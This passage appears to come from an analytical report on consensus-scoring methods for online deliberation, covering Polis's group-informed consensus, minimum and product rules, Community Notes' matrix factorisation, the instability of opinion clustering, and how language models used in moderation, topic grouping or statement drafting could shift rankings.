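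The minimum rule can also score a whole list of statements. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) defines a list's consensus as the highest minimum-rule score of any statement on it. A list of ten therefore scores well if it has a single statement that all political groups approve of, even if the other nine are partisan.

### Sixty supporters in unequal groups

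The product rule and the minimum rule can rank two statements differently even when both have the same number of supporters. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 100 voters, split into groups of 70 and 30, in which 60 voters approve of each statement.

| | Approvers in the group of 70 | Approvers in the group of 30 | Product of the rates | Lowest rate |
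|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rates | 42 (60%) | 18 (60%) | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Equal numbers | 30 (43%) | 30 (100%) | 0.43 | 0.43 |

For a given number of approvers, the minimum rule gives the highest score when both groups approve at the same rate, while the product gives the highest score when the same number of people approve in each group. When group sizes are fixed, ranking by the product is the same as ranking by the number of pairs of approvers with one person from each group, apart from the effect of Polis's small constants. With 60 approvers, equal rates give 42 × 18 = 756 pairs and equal numbers give 30 × 30 = 900. Blair and colleagues call the principle of counting these pairs connectivity, and the preference for equal rates proportionality.

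The product therefore gives members of the smaller group more weight. With 42 approvers in the larger group and 18 in the smaller, one more approver in the smaller group creates 42 new pairs, while one more in the larger group creates 18. Replacing approvers in the larger group with the same number in the smaller group raises a statement's score until the two counts are equal or everyone in the smaller group approves.

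This is useful if the main danger is that a majority will ignore a minority. But 40 of the 70 people in the larger group don't approve of the statement that ranks first by the product, so presenting it to a council as something both groups want would be misleading. The minimum rule seems better for that purpose.

A scoring rule can also give larger groups more weight, but not in full proportion to their size. *Community by Design* points to the grant-funding system Gitcoin, which builds on an old idea of weighting groups by the square root of their size. Groups of 70 and 30 would then have weights of about 8.4 and 5.5, or roughly 60 to 40.

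### Averaging over many splits

Blair and colleagues' main objection applies to both rules. Each relies on a single division of the participants, but people who disagree about taxes may agree about policing. A statement can therefore win agreement across one division but not another.

An alternative method divides participants by their responses to each statement, so it doesn't need clustering. To score statement X, it separates the people who approve of another statement, Y, from those who don't, and measures the support for X in each group. It repeats this for every other statement and averages the results.

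Blair and colleagues illustrate this with six voters. Voters 1 to 4 approve of X, and voters 1 and 5 approve of Y. Of the two voters who approve of Y, one approves of X, a rate of 1/2. Of the other four, three approve of X, a rate of 3/4. The product of these rates is 3/8 and the minimum is 1/2. Y's approval rate is 1/4 among the voters who approve of X and 1/2 among the rest, so Y scores lower than X by both the product and the minimum.

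They also prove that any score with three properties must be an average of this kind. First, the score ignores who the voters are. Second, it stays the same if every voter is duplicated. Third, if X is scored against two separate sets of statements, its score against both sets together is the average of the two scores, weighted by the number of statements in each set. The first two properties are hard to object to. The third is the main reason the score has to be an average, and a convener who thinks some disagreements matter more than others has reason to reject it.

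The theorem leaves open how to score X on each split. One of the options that Blair and colleagues propose is pairwise disagreement:

score on one split = 4 × (share of all voters who approve of both X and Y) × (share of all voters who approve of X but not Y)

Like the product, this method gives a higher score when equal numbers of supporters come from each group. In the example with groups of 70 and 30, a statement scores 0.36 if 30 people in each group approve of it, and 0.30 if 42 people in the larger group and 18 in the smaller one do. But the method gives less weight to statements with lopsided votes, so one that 99 percent of people approve of has little effect on the scores of the others.

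The name comes from a second way to calculate the same ranking. For each statement, this method takes every pair of people who approve of it, finds the share of all statements on which the two voted differently, and adds up these shares. In the six-voter example, X has four supporters, who form six pairs. Voter 1 disagrees with each of the other three about Y, so three pairs disagree. Y has one pair of supporters, voters 1 and 5, who disagree about X. X therefore scores three times as high as Y, the same ratio as the formula's 1/3 and 1/9.

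The score depends on the average disagreement among a statement's supporters multiplied by the square of its approval rate. If one statement has half as many supporters as another, its supporters must disagree four times as much for the two scores to match. Blair and colleagues also offer a "harmonic" version, in which the supporters would need to disagree only twice as much.

Pairwise disagreement doesn't depend on which groups a statement's opponents belong to. Suppose 30 people in each group approve of a statement. With groups of 70 and 30, all 40 opponents are in the larger group, and the product is 0.43. With two groups of 50, each group has 20 opponents, and the product is 0.36. Pairwise disagreement is 0.36 in both cases. Opposition from both groups could be a worse sign because it is broader, or a single united bloc of opponents could be worse because the policy would be imposed on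 people with a shared grievance. Blair and colleagues don't decide which is worse, and chose a score that gives both cases the same value.

They propose a family of scores with an adjustable number, p, for people who prefer equal rates. At p = 1 the score is the overall approval rate. As p falls, the lower of the two groups' rates counts for more, until the score becomes the minimum rule. In the earlier example, the statement with 60 percent support in both groups scores 0.60 at every value of p. The statement with 43 and 100 percent support scores 0.60 at p = 1, 0.55 at p = 0 and 0.43 under the minimum rule. A convener could use p to choose openly how much to penalise uneven support.

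Averaging over splits makes the scores depend on which statements people submit instead of on one clustering. If residents send in ten versions of a demand for lower rents, the split over rent counts ten times. Blair and colleagues expect contentious issues to attract more statements anyway, and they rely on moderators to remove irrelevant ones. But removing repeats, as the moderators did in Bowling Green, would also change the scores, so the scores depend on the moderation rules too.

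### Community Notes: viewpoints instead of groups

Community Notes contributors rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X says a note needs approval "from different points of view". The algorithm has no information about anyone's politics, so it infers these points of view from the ratings, without using groups or splits.

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, who developed the method at Twitter, predict each rating as a sum:

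predicted rating = general level + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

Ratings run from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful). A viewpoint is a positive or negative number. The last term raises the predicted rating when the rater's and the note's viewpoints have the same sign, and lowers it when the signs differ. The algorithm adjusts the numbers to match the actual ratings as closely as possible, and the note's helpfulness term becomes its score.

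Suppose two raters of average leniency have viewpoints of −1 and +1, and the general level is 0.3. A partisan note with a helpfulness of 0.2 and a viewpoint of 0.5 has predicted ratings of 0.0 and 1.0. A note with a helpfulness of 0.5 and a viewpoint of 0.1 has predicted ratings of 0.7 and 0.9. Wojcik and colleagues set the threshold for publication at a helpfulness of 0.40, so only the second note would appear. Notes at −0.08 or below count as not helpful, and those in between need more ratings.

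If only people with a viewpoint of +1 have rated a note, and they all liked it, the note could be helpful or could simply suit their side. The algorithm attributes most of their approval to viewpoint because it penalises large values as well as prediction errors, and the penalty is five times as heavy on the helpfulness term (0.15 times its square) as on the note's viewpoint (0.03 times its square). If the ratings are 0.6 higher than the other terms predict, the penalty for making up the difference is lowest when the note's viewpoint supplies 0.5 and its helpfulness 0.1. Once people with a viewpoint of −1 give equally high ratings, the note's viewpoint can't account for both groups' ratings, so the helpfulness term has to rise.

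Wojcik and colleagues tested an early version of the algorithm in a December 2021 survey with 7,387 respondents. They compared the notes it selected with those chosen by simpler methods, such as requiring 84 percent of raters to find a note helpful. On average, Democrats found the notes it selected about three percentage points more helpful, and Republicans about ten points. This is fairly good evidence that the algorithm finds notes with broader appeal than a supermajority rule does. However, its developers ran the test, and finding a note helpful is different from agreeing with a proposal.

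The viewpoint numbers also offer a rough check for one-sidedness. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) fitted a version with two viewpoint numbers per note and tested how well the first number separated published notes from rejected ones. The score was 0.44, where 0.5 is chance, so neither end of the main axis had much advantage.

After a first round of scoring, the original procedure removed raters whose early ratings had matched the provisional results less than 66 percent of the time, along with some people who had written poorly rated notes. These filters removed about half of the raters and ratings before the final round. That may make sense for fact-checking, where some raters are careless or malicious, but in a public consultation it would be hard to justify discarding residents' votes because they disagreed with a provisional consensus.

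The heavy penalty on helpfulness also makes a note's score depend on its number of ratings. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, calculates that the penalty works like adding about nine ratings of zero helpfulness to every note. Polis adds only two imaginary votes per group, one of which is an agreement, so a new statement on Polis starts in the middle of the scale, while a new note starts at zero.

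Laprevotte's formula scores a note by taking the average amount by which its ratings exceed what leniency and viewpoint predict, then multiplying by k / (k + 9), where k is the number of ratings. A note with an average of 0.6 needs 18 ratings to reach the threshold of 0.40, and one with an average of 0.5 needs 36. Laprevotte examined 529,847 notes that had passed X's other main tests but fell short on helpfulness. About a third of them would eventually pass if later ratings resembled the earlier ones. Since late 2025, X has used a second model that can publish notes with fewer ratings.

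A supporting rating can lower a note's score. Suppose a note has just reached the 0.40 threshold with 36 ratings, and another person from its own side rates it helpful. The model already predicted most of that approval, so the new rating exceeds the prediction by only 0.2. This lowers the average, and the note falls below the threshold. Under the product or minimum rule, an extra agreement never lowers the score as long as the groups stay fixed. This is an advantage for a consultation, because the convener can honestly tell participants that agreeing with a statement won't hurt it.

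Konya and colleagues nevertheless used the Community Notes model alongside the minimum rule, fitting it to agree and disagree votes on statements. They kept the statements that passed the minimum rule, as well as those that scored high on the equivalent of the helpfulness term and had a viewpoint close to zero. A statement that drew agreement from both sides of the main conflict could then be kept even if one small demographic group seemed to dislike it.

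People who vote only a few times pose a further difficulty. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) points out that the model treats new raters as neutral until they have rated enough notes to reveal a viewpoint, and that ratings from apparently neutral raters affect a note's score most. This could matter more in a consultation than on X, because most Polis participants visit only once.

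On divisive subjects, requiring support from both sides also means that an accurate note stays hidden if only one side finds it helpful. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026) analysed 1.9 million notes and 135 million ratings in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, and argue that Community Notes leaves too much polarising content without a note.

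X publishes the algorithm and data behind Community Notes, so anyone can inspect them, but the model has about nine million numbers, which X recalculates every hour. A Polis score is easier to check, because a resident who has the group totals could do it with a calculator.

### No score reads the text

These scores use only the record of who voted how, so replacing every statement with a number after voting closed wouldn't change them. Blair and colleagues describe their approach as "deliberately agnostic to semantic content". The formulas therefore can't favor left-wing wording, polite wording or long statements in the way a model judge can. Any such bias has to come from the voters, or from whoever supplies the statements, the groups or the missing votes.

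The formulas use only votes, so a detailed plan and a platitude with the same votes get the same score. Blair and colleagues suggest that moderators or a language model could rate how substantial each statement is, so that splits over platitudes or off-topic remarks count for less. This might improve the ranking, but if a model gave the ratings, its judgement of the texts would again affect the order.

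Some scores called "bridging" are calculated without votes. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (2025) ranked comments from Remesh in several ways, including by approval across diverse groups and by a "bridging" score that averaged seven ratings from Jigsaw's text classifiers. Because the classifiers rate only the text, a blunt demand that every group supports could score poorly for its tone.

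## How opinion groups are found and how far they can be trusted

Group-informed consensus and the minimum rule both require each participant to be assigned to a group. Polis computes the groups from the votes and updates them as new votes arrive. It fills the gaps in the vote matrix, reduces the matrix to a two-dimensional map, and divides the people on the map into groups. The choices made at each step can change which statement ranks first, even if every vote is genuine.

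### Filling the gaps

Polis replaces each empty cell with the average of the votes on that statement. In the ride-hailing example, Ana, Chloe and Eva agreed that drivers need liability insurance, and nobody else voted on it. The average is +1, so Polis would treat Ben, Dev and Femi as if they had agreed too. On whether app drivers should follow every taxi rule, two people agreed and two disagreed, so Chloe and Dev would each get a 0.

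The filled-in votes are used only to form the groups. The score counts only the votes people cast, so Femi's filled-in support for insurance isn't counted in the statement's agreement rate. But it can affect which group Femi is placed in, and the score depends on the groups.

Grossi (2026) notes in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* that this method may seem crude, and that filling gaps may be undemocratic because it attributes attitudes to people who never expressed them. The second objection seems stronger against Remesh, which counts predicted votes in its agreement rates, than against Polis, which fills gaps with an average that is closer to a placeholder.

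Averages also pull people who vote rarely towards the middle of the map, since most of their row consists of other people's opinions. To correct for this, Polis multiplies a person's distance from the centre by

√(number of statements / number that this person voted on)

The correction moves someone who voted on 25 of 100 statements twice as far from the center. Small and colleagues call it "somewhat ad hoc". It works best if a person's first votes are no more revealing than later ones would be. Polis tends to show the most revealing statements first, so the correction can move people too far.

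Polis usually leaves out participants who cast fewer than seven votes. In Gelauff's records, a quarter of participants cast six or fewer in their first session, and few of them came back. The rule may therefore exclude about a quarter of participants, whose votes don't count towards any group's agreement rate.

### Reducing the matrix to a map

With 98 statements, each participant has a position in a space of 98 dimensions. Polis reduces these to two using principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which participants differ most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they differ most. The result is the flat map with the smallest total squared distance between people's original positions and their positions on the map.

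In vTaiwan's Uber consultation, the first direction ran from support for Uber to opposition and captured 22 percent of the variation in the votes. The second mostly reflected attitudes to regulation and captured 6.2 percent. The map therefore left out about 72 percent of the variation. Much of this may have been noise or opinions held by only a few people, but if there was a third real division, Polis had little chance of finding it.

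Grossi points out that principal component analysis was not designed for yes-or-no data, and asks whether its objective is the right one for a democratic process. One consequence of that objective is that large divisions count for more than small ones. If everyone votes on a statement and nobody passes, the variation in its votes is

4 × share who agree × share who disagree

A statement that splits people evenly gives 1, while one that 5 percent of people reject gives 0.19. A small minority therefore has little influence on the map unless it differs from everyone else on many statements.

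### Dividing the map into groups

Polis then uses k-means, an algorithm that divides points on a map into a chosen number of groups, k. It starts with k centre points and assigns each person to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average position of the people assigned to it, reassigns everyone, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Polis does this twice, first sorting people into up to 100 small clusters so that the display updates quickly, then combining those clusters into two to five opinion groups.

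To choose the number of groups, Polis compares the silhouette coefficient for each option. For one point on the map, this is

(b − a) / the larger of a and b

where a is the average distance to the other members of its own group and b is the average distance to the members of the nearest other group. If a is 1 and b is 4, the silhouette is 0.75. Polis chooses the number of groups with the best average, but only switches to a new number once it has come out best four times in a row. Otherwise the groups on participants' screens would keep changing early on.

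The silhouette score can only be calculated for two or more groups, so Polis can't use it to conclude that there is only one. Even if everyone in a consultation thinks much alike, the procedure will still divide them in whichever way scores best.

The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups* says there is no one "right way" to detect groups. It describes k-means as old, simple and very limited in the patterns it can find, but also as predictable and easy to interpret. Those strengths make k-means a reasonable choice for a live display, but they justify it less well when the groups determine a ranking that officials will read.

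Grossi also worries that k-means can put people in a group whose centre is far from their own position. This affects the score. Suppose 95 people vote on a plan to close a rural road. Fifty townspeople and 40 suburban residents support it, and five farmers oppose it.

| How the algorithm groups people | Estimated agreement in each group | Group-informed consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Townspeople; suburban residents with farmers | 0.98, 0.87 | 0.86 |
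| Townspeople; suburban residents; farmers | 0.98, 0.98, 0.14 | 0.14 |

The votes are the same in both rows. The farmers can keep the plan off the top of the list if they have their own group, but their opposition barely shows if they share one with the suburban residents. Researchers have developed fairer clustering methods, which Grossi recommends exploring, but someone would still have to decide how large a group must be to deserve separate treatment.

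### The same votes can give different groups

When new votes come in, Polis starts from the map and group centres of its last update, which saves computing time and keeps the display steady. The final groups therefore depend partly on the order in which people voted. The exported data includes only the final state, so Gelauff could not reproduce the reported groups.

Gelauff tested how much this history matters by applying Polis's rules to the final votes alone. Of the 119 consultations, 114 had a reported number of groups, and the recalculation was possible for 112.

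| Number of groups | Reported by Polis | Recalculated from the final votes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85 (75%) | 70 (63%) |
| 3 | 20 (18%) | 15 (13%) |
| 4 | 6 (5%) | 15 (13%) |
| 5 | 3 (3%) | 12 (11%) |

The two methods gave the same number of groups in 70 of 112 consultations. In 33 others the recalculation found more groups, and in nine it found fewer. The 70 matches may overstate the agreement, since the methods can find the same number of groups but put different people in them.

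When Gelauff repeated the calculation six times with different random starting points, the groups were identical in nearly 98 percent of cases, so the starting points don't explain the discrepancy. Gelauff finds that the same final votes support more than one set of groups, and doesn't treat the recalculated groups as the correct ones. Yet official reports, journalists and researchers often present the number of groups as a fact about the public. A two-group result from Polis is weak evidence that a town is divided into two camps.

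How much the scores change with the grouping matters more for a ranking. Blair and colleagues measured this while checking their software on 371 statements from a Polis dataset called BG2050 Volunteers. They reproduced Polis's scores almost exactly when they used its groups. They then formed their own groups with a method as close to Polis's as they could manage, but calculated in one go. The two rankings were similar, with a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 means the same order. But about one in nine pairs of statements switched order, and at least one statement's score moved by 0.565 on a scale from 0 to 1.

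This result comes from one dataset, and most of its ranking stayed the same. A convener could probably trust the broad division between popular and unpopular statements, but shouldn't rely much on the difference between third and eighth place. Gelauff advises regrouping the participants after voting closes, using all the votes and a method that the convener has chosen for a stated reason. The convener could also publish the group memberships, without names, so that anyone can recalculate the scores.

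### Which statements get votes

The groups and scores also depend on which cells of the matrix people fill in, and Polis influences that through its weighted lottery. A statement's chance of appearing next is proportional to its priority:

priority = [a × (1 − p) × (1 + E) × (1 + 8 × 2^(−S/5))]²

S is the number of votes the statement has received, including passes. The estimated shares of people who agree and who pass are a and p, calculated with the same small constants as group-informed consensus. E is the statement's extremity, which measures how strongly a vote on it would separate someone from the centre of the map. The last factor favours new statements, starting at 9 and falling to 3 after ten votes.

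With extremity set to zero, the formula gives these priorities:

| Votes so far | Priority |
|---|---|
| None | 5.06 |
| 5, all passes | 0.01 |
| 30, all agree | 1.11 |
| 30, half agree and half disagree | 0.30 |
| 30, all disagree | 0.001 |

The strong tilt towards agreement comes from squaring *a*. After 30 votes, *a* is 31/32 for a statement that everyone supports and 1/32 for one that everyone rejects. The first value is 31 times the second, and squaring raises that ratio to 961.

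The Computational Democracy Project's *Semi Randomly* states that more divisive statements are more likely to appear. Under the formula, this is true only when a statement's extremity outweighs the penalty for disagreement. In the table, the evenly divided statement would need an extremity of about 0.94 to match the unanimous one, and a statement that only a fifth of voters support would need about 3.4.

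Showing rejected statements less often makes sense because most people cast a few dozen votes at most, and asking them about ideas that nobody likes wastes their time. But early votes on a demand that matters to a small minority can look much like early votes on a bad idea. Polis then collects fewer votes on that demand and fills more of its column with an average that mostly reflects the majority.

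Early passes are even more damaging. In the table, five of them cut a new statement's priority almost 500-fold. People may pass because a statement is unclear or irrelevant, but The Computational Democracy Project acknowledges a debate about whether technical language also leads them to pass on expert statements. A precise proposal about stormwater permits could rarely be shown again after a few confused readers pass on it.

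According to Gelauff, Polis gave all statements an equal chance of being shown until January 2018, and the bug of 2025 and 2026 restored equal chances. While the bug lasted, conveners who relied on the documentation misunderstood how their data was collected. The bug may have made some results easier to interpret, since missing votes no longer depended on which statements were popular. Gelauff suggests using it as a natural experiment, but someone would first have to establish which consultations it affected.

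Even if every statement had an equal chance of being shown, the missing votes wouldn't be random. Statements submitted early have more time to collect votes, and participants who arrive early never see later statements unless they return. The system also automatically records an agree vote from each statement's author, which may be wrong. Gelauff used authors' earlier votes to predict their real opinions and found that in 18.5 percent of cases with a usable prediction, the author would probably have disagreed. These predictions are rough. Each author adds only one automatic vote to a statement, so the effect should be small except on statements with very few votes.

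### What missing votes do to the ranking

Blair and colleagues tested how stable rankings are when most votes are missing. They needed complete data, so they used two sets of ballots from French presidential elections, on which voters could approve of as many candidates as they liked. The 2002 set had 2,597 voters and 16 candidates, and the 2007 set had 2,836 voters and 12 candidates. The researchers ranked the candidates using all the votes, then deleted some votes and ranked the candidates again. They kept between 5 and 95 percent of the votes and ran 20 trials at each level.

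In one version, they deleted votes at random. In another, they simulated Polis's lottery, so that popular and revealing candidates kept more of their votes. They compared each resulting ranking with the ranking from the full data, using a correlation that is 1 for the same order, 0 for no relation and −1 for the reverse order.

With random deletion, the Polis ranking became noticeably less accurate once fewer than half of the votes remained. It did worse under the simulated lottery. When few votes remained, its correlation with the full ranking was negative in both elections, so candidates near the top of the full ranking tended to come out near the bottom. The two scores that average over many splits stayed close to their full-data rankings. Blair and colleagues think the Polis score probably did worse because it depends on a single clustering step, which becomes unreliable when data is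 scarce. In the Polis datasets they looked at, the median consultation had only 15.5 percent of its possible votes.

The comparison behind that last figure is probably too harsh. Fifteen percent of 16 candidates is about two votes per person, while 15 percent of 128 statements, the median number in Gelauff's records, is about 19. Blair and colleagues describe the Polis method as requiring at least seven votes per person. If they applied that rule in this test, keeping a random 15 percent of votes would have left about 15 of the 2,597 voters in the 2002 data and about two of the 2,836 in the 2007 data. Even with half the votes kept, around 60 percent of the 2007 voters would have fallen below the minimum. Much of the decline could then come from excluding almost all the voters, which wouldn't happen in a consultation with more than a hundred statements.

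The test also compared each method only with its own full-data ranking, so it measured stability rather than quality. On three smaller datasets, with 60 to 82 voters, the Polis score came closer to the alternatives but still did worse overall.

The experiment gives good reason not to rely on one set of groups when the matrix is nearly empty, but it can't show how wrong a typical Polis ranking is. A better test would be to pay a few hundred people to vote on every statement in a consultation with a hundred or more statements, then delete votes in the pattern that the lottery produces. In the meantime, a convener can delete a random tenth of the votes, regroup the participants and see which statements stay near the top.

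### Grouping statements by their text

Polis groups people, the rows of the matrix, whereas a language model can group statements, the columns, by what they say and without needing votes. *Machine Learning for Enhancing Deliberation in Online Political Discussions and Participatory Processes* (Behrendt, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes how repeated contributions make it hard for participants to find proposals to support and for authorities to evaluate submissions. Grouping statements by content addresses this problem.

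A common method turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, and then merges the closest texts. *When Models Disagree* (2026) used it to compare how four language models and a person had labelled the same public comments. The researchers merged labels whose average similarity was at least 0.6 out of a maximum of 1. They chose this limit so that "Reduced food access" and "Reduces food access" would count as one concern while different concerns would stay separate.

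A model can then name the groups. In *Grievance Politics vs. Policy Debates* (2026), a study of conservative posts on Truth Social and Reddit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 received ten keywords and 20 representative posts for each of 60 topics. For each topic, it returned a name of two to five words, some alternatives, a confidence score and a short explanation. The researchers merged overlapping topics until 37 remained, partly by comparing the model's names. A bad name could therefore affect which topics they merged and how readers understood them.

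Model slant could enter at several points in a process like this, most simply when the model merges positions that differ. "Close the shelter" and "close the shelter once a bigger one opens" share most of their words, but supporters of the second may strongly oppose the first. If a model counts both groups as supporting one demand, it reports a larger camp than exists. A slanted model might make this mistake more often with the side whose distinctions it handles less well.

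The names a model chooses can be loaded too. It could file the same ten statements under "tax relief" or "cuts to public services", and each heading would give a council member who reads only the headings a different idea of what residents want.

A less obvious danger is that a model may divide one side's statements into more topics than the other's. Suppose each side submits 20 statements, and the model sorts the left's into five topics and the right's into one. Officials who read the top two statements in each topic will see ten from the left and two from the right, even if votes determine the order within every topic. A convener could test for this by rewriting each statement as its opposite, rerunning the prompt and checking whether the two sides' topic counts swap.

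None of these studies measured political slant in topic grouping, so how often it happens is unknown. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* found that models' summaries represent unusual opinions less well, and topic grouping could have the same effect on opinions that fit no large topic.

Grouping people by votes avoids these dangers because the calculation doesn't use the wording of the statements. It can also reveal alliances that the wording would not suggest, such as cyclists and shopkeepers who vote alike. But Polis doesn't name its groups. To help people interpret them, it picks out the statements on which a group votes differently from everyone else, mainly by comparing the chance that a member votes a certain way with the chance that a non-member does. If 80 percent of a group agrees with a statement and 20 percent of everyone else does, the ratio is 4. Someone still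 has to read those statements and choose a label such as "pro-Uber". If a language model writes the label, its slant can affect how officials see the group, but not the score.

The two methods are often combined. *Talk to the City*, a tool from the AI Objectives Institute, uses a language model to extract arguments and arrange them by topic. One of its reports applied this to Polis data and let readers filter the arguments by level of consensus. Models can also affect the opinion groups. If a model removes repeated statements about an issue, the matrix has fewer columns on that issue and the issue has less influence on the map, so people may end up in different groups.

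Grossi shares the concern in *Rules Before Oracles* about calculations that citizens can't repeat, and would keep language models out of central tasks like these where the stakes are high. He would accept a simpler algorithm even if it worked less well. Citizens can't repeat the calculation behind Polis's present groups either, but recalculating the groups once from the final votes would fix that.

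### When one side stays away

All of this assumes that the people who disagree have taken part. Imagine a town split evenly between left and right, where the council asks for ideas about housing. Left-wing groups share the link and right-wing groups don't, so 970 of the 1,000 participants are on the left. The left-wing participants disagree about whether the council should build homes or cap private rents, and Polis finds two groups that differ on that question. One has 600 people, all left-wing. The other has 400, including the 30 right-wing participants.

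Everyone then votes on the statement "Raise the property tax to pay for affordable housing". Ninety percent of the left-wing participants in each group agree, and all 30 right-wing participants disagree. Agreement is 90 percent in the first group and 83 percent in the second, so the statement scores 0.75 and probably ranks near the top. Yet if the absent residents share the views of the participants on their own side, only 45 percent of the town supports it.

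Polis has found real groups, but it has divided people by the wrong disagreement. By the formula given earlier, a statement that divides the 600 from the 400 has a variation of 0.96, while one that divides the 970 from the 30 has a variation of only 0.12. Unless the 30 differ from the rest on a great many statements, the map will reflect the disagreement within the left. If Polis had put the 30 in their own group, the same votes would have given the tax rise a score of 0.03.

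The scores that average over many splits don't solve this, because the participants also supply the statements that create the splits. In this town, most of those statements would concern disputes within the left. The ranking also wouldn't be a useful check on a language model with a left-wing slant. The two lists might well agree, but only because the participants leaned the same way as the model.

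A one-sided turnout can suit a consultation's purpose. The largest consultation in Gelauff's collection, with 33,547 participants, came from Aufstehen, a left-wing movement founded in Germany in 2018. It asked its early supporters what it should stand for, so the organisers needed to know where groups of supporters agreed. That agreement would not show that Germans in general agreed, however many supporters took part.

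vTaiwan's organisers reduced the risk by recruiting from both sides. According to Small and colleagues, they invited taxi drivers and Uber drivers as well as passengers, and paid for Facebook advertising to reach people of different genders in different places. This is a large part of why agreement between the two groups in that consultation meant something.

A convener can also check who took part. Polis allows statements about the participants themselves, such as "I own a cat" (Gelauff's example), and leaves them out of the grouping. In the imaginary town, a statement like "I voted for a right-wing party at the last election" would have shown 3 percent agreement, when the council expected about 50 percent. A gap that wide would be hard to miss even if some people passed or lied.

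A convener who knows about the gap could set the groups in advance by party. The tax rise would then rank lower, but 30 people who chose to take part would represent half the town, and they may not be typical of that half. Recruiting more right-wing residents before voting closes would be better. If none take part, their agreement rate on every statement is unknown, and Polis's formula would set it to one half.

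## Whether votes keep a model's lean out of the ranking

Imagine a city that runs the same consultation twice, with the same residents and the same formula but with language models from two different companies. If the statements come out in the same order both times, the choice of model hasn't affected the ranking. A ranking by cross-group votes passes this test when four premises hold:

- The score depends only on the votes and the opinion groups.
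- The groups depend only on the votes.
- People cast all the votes, and no model influences how they vote.
- Every statement that people submit has a fair chance of being seen.

If no model affects who votes on which statements, or how they vote, then changing the model doesn't change the vote matrix, so the groups and scores computed from it stay the same too. The scores also stay the same if a convener fixes the groups in advance, for instance by age or party, as long as no model assigns people to them.

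The argument requires only that no language model decides which statements people see, so the premise of fair exposure is stronger than necessary. Polis uses a lottery that shows some statements far more often than others, but changing the language model wouldn't change the lottery. Fair exposure still matters because unequal exposure can skew a ranking that is free of a model's lean, as can one-sided turnout. The argument therefore shows only that the model adds no slant of its own, not that the list is neutral.

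For its first decade, Polis fitted this argument well because it used no language processing. Small, Vendrov and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis*, then proposed six tasks for language models and tried several of them with Anthropic's Claude. The tasks, ordered roughly from safest to most speculative, were finding topics, writing summaries, moderating, choosing which statement to show next, drafting consensus statements and predicting votes. Finding topics and writing summaries do not affect the scores if the model does them only after voting has closed, but the other four tasks can.

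This help could be useful because tools built on short statements and votes can do little to process the meaning of what people write, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* points out. It could also save staff time, since they can spend dozens of hours analysing a single Polis consultation.

### Removing, merging and rewording statements

A statement that a moderator rejects gets no votes, so no formula can rank it. Suppose left-wing and right-wing residents each submit 100 statements, and one in ten from each side would win support across the groups. A model removes 40 of the left's statements and 60 of the right's as abusive or off-topic, regardless of how popular they would have been. Of the statements that would win support across the groups, about six from the left and four from the right remain. Even if residents' votes rank those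 ten correctly, the left has more statements at the top because of the model's moderation.

Merging statements can distort the ranking even when a model treats both sides alike. Say 80 percent of tenants and 30 percent of landlords would agree with "Cap all rents", while 75 percent of tenants and 60 percent of landlords would agree with "Cap rent rises at the rate of inflation". If the model deletes the second as a duplicate of the first, it removes the statement that both groups could accept. The best score on rent control under the minimum rule then falls from 0.60 to 0.30, and a reader would conclude that landlords reject the whole idea.

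Rewording has a similar effect, because wording affects agreement, as it did in vTaiwan's Uber consultation. If a model softens one side's complaints more than the other's, the softer complaints will probably get more agreement across the groups, even though every vote for them is genuine.

Small and colleagues acknowledge that human moderators can also silence some participants or bias the results, so the fair comparison is between a model and the staff it replaces. A convener could save every submission, have a second model and a staff member moderate the same batch, and let through any statement they disagree on. This has to happen while voting is open, because a convener who reran the moderation afterwards would learn which statements another model would have kept, but not how people would have voted on them.

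### Statements that a model writes

Experienced Polis facilitators sometimes add their own statements to test whether a possible point of agreement has wide support. Small and colleagues had Claude try this with data from a 2018 consultation in Bowling Green, seven years before the one described earlier. One of Claude's suggestions included the words "we all want a safe, supportive and thriving community". The researchers didn't ask residents to vote on the suggestions, so nobody knows how they would have scored.

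They did raise the question of whether to label statements written by a model. People may vote differently on a statement if they know a model wrote it, but hiding that would be dishonest. One of their solutions is to reveal each statement's source immediately after a person votes on it.

Votes give some protection against a model's lean, because a one-sided statement should do badly in the group it offends, but they give less protection against a one-sided choice of subjects. If a model drafts ten skilful compromises about bus routes and none about taxes, statements about buses may dominate the top of the ranking, even if residents could also have agreed on a tax.

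Community Notes has provided a large live test of whether people on different political sides approve of model-written text. X lets outside developers run "AI writers", which propose notes on posts that users have flagged, and it labels these notes as AI-created. People rate them under the same rules as any other note. Li and Bakker (2026) built such a writer for *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* and ran it from November 2025 to January 2026. It published 1,614 notes, which they compared with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people.

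Raters on the left, in the middle and on the right all gave the model's notes higher ratings on average than human notes, on the usual scale from 0 to 1, but the size of the gain varied.

| Raters' viewpoint | Estimated gain for model-written notes |
|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 0.095 |
| Neutral | 0.098 |
| Right-leaning | 0.012 |

The gain also shrank among raters with more extreme viewpoints. Raters count as right-leaning above +0.15 and left-leaning below −0.15, and the curve that Li and Bakker fitted implies that the gain disappears at about +0.55 on the right and −1.0 on the left. It also implies that raters further right than +0.55 would on average have preferred the human notes.

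This could mean that the model's notes leaned left compared with the human ones, or that people on the right distrust anything with an AI label. The study can't separate the two explanations. In either case, the difference would affect a note's score, since the Community Notes algorithm gives less credit for approval that comes mainly from one side.

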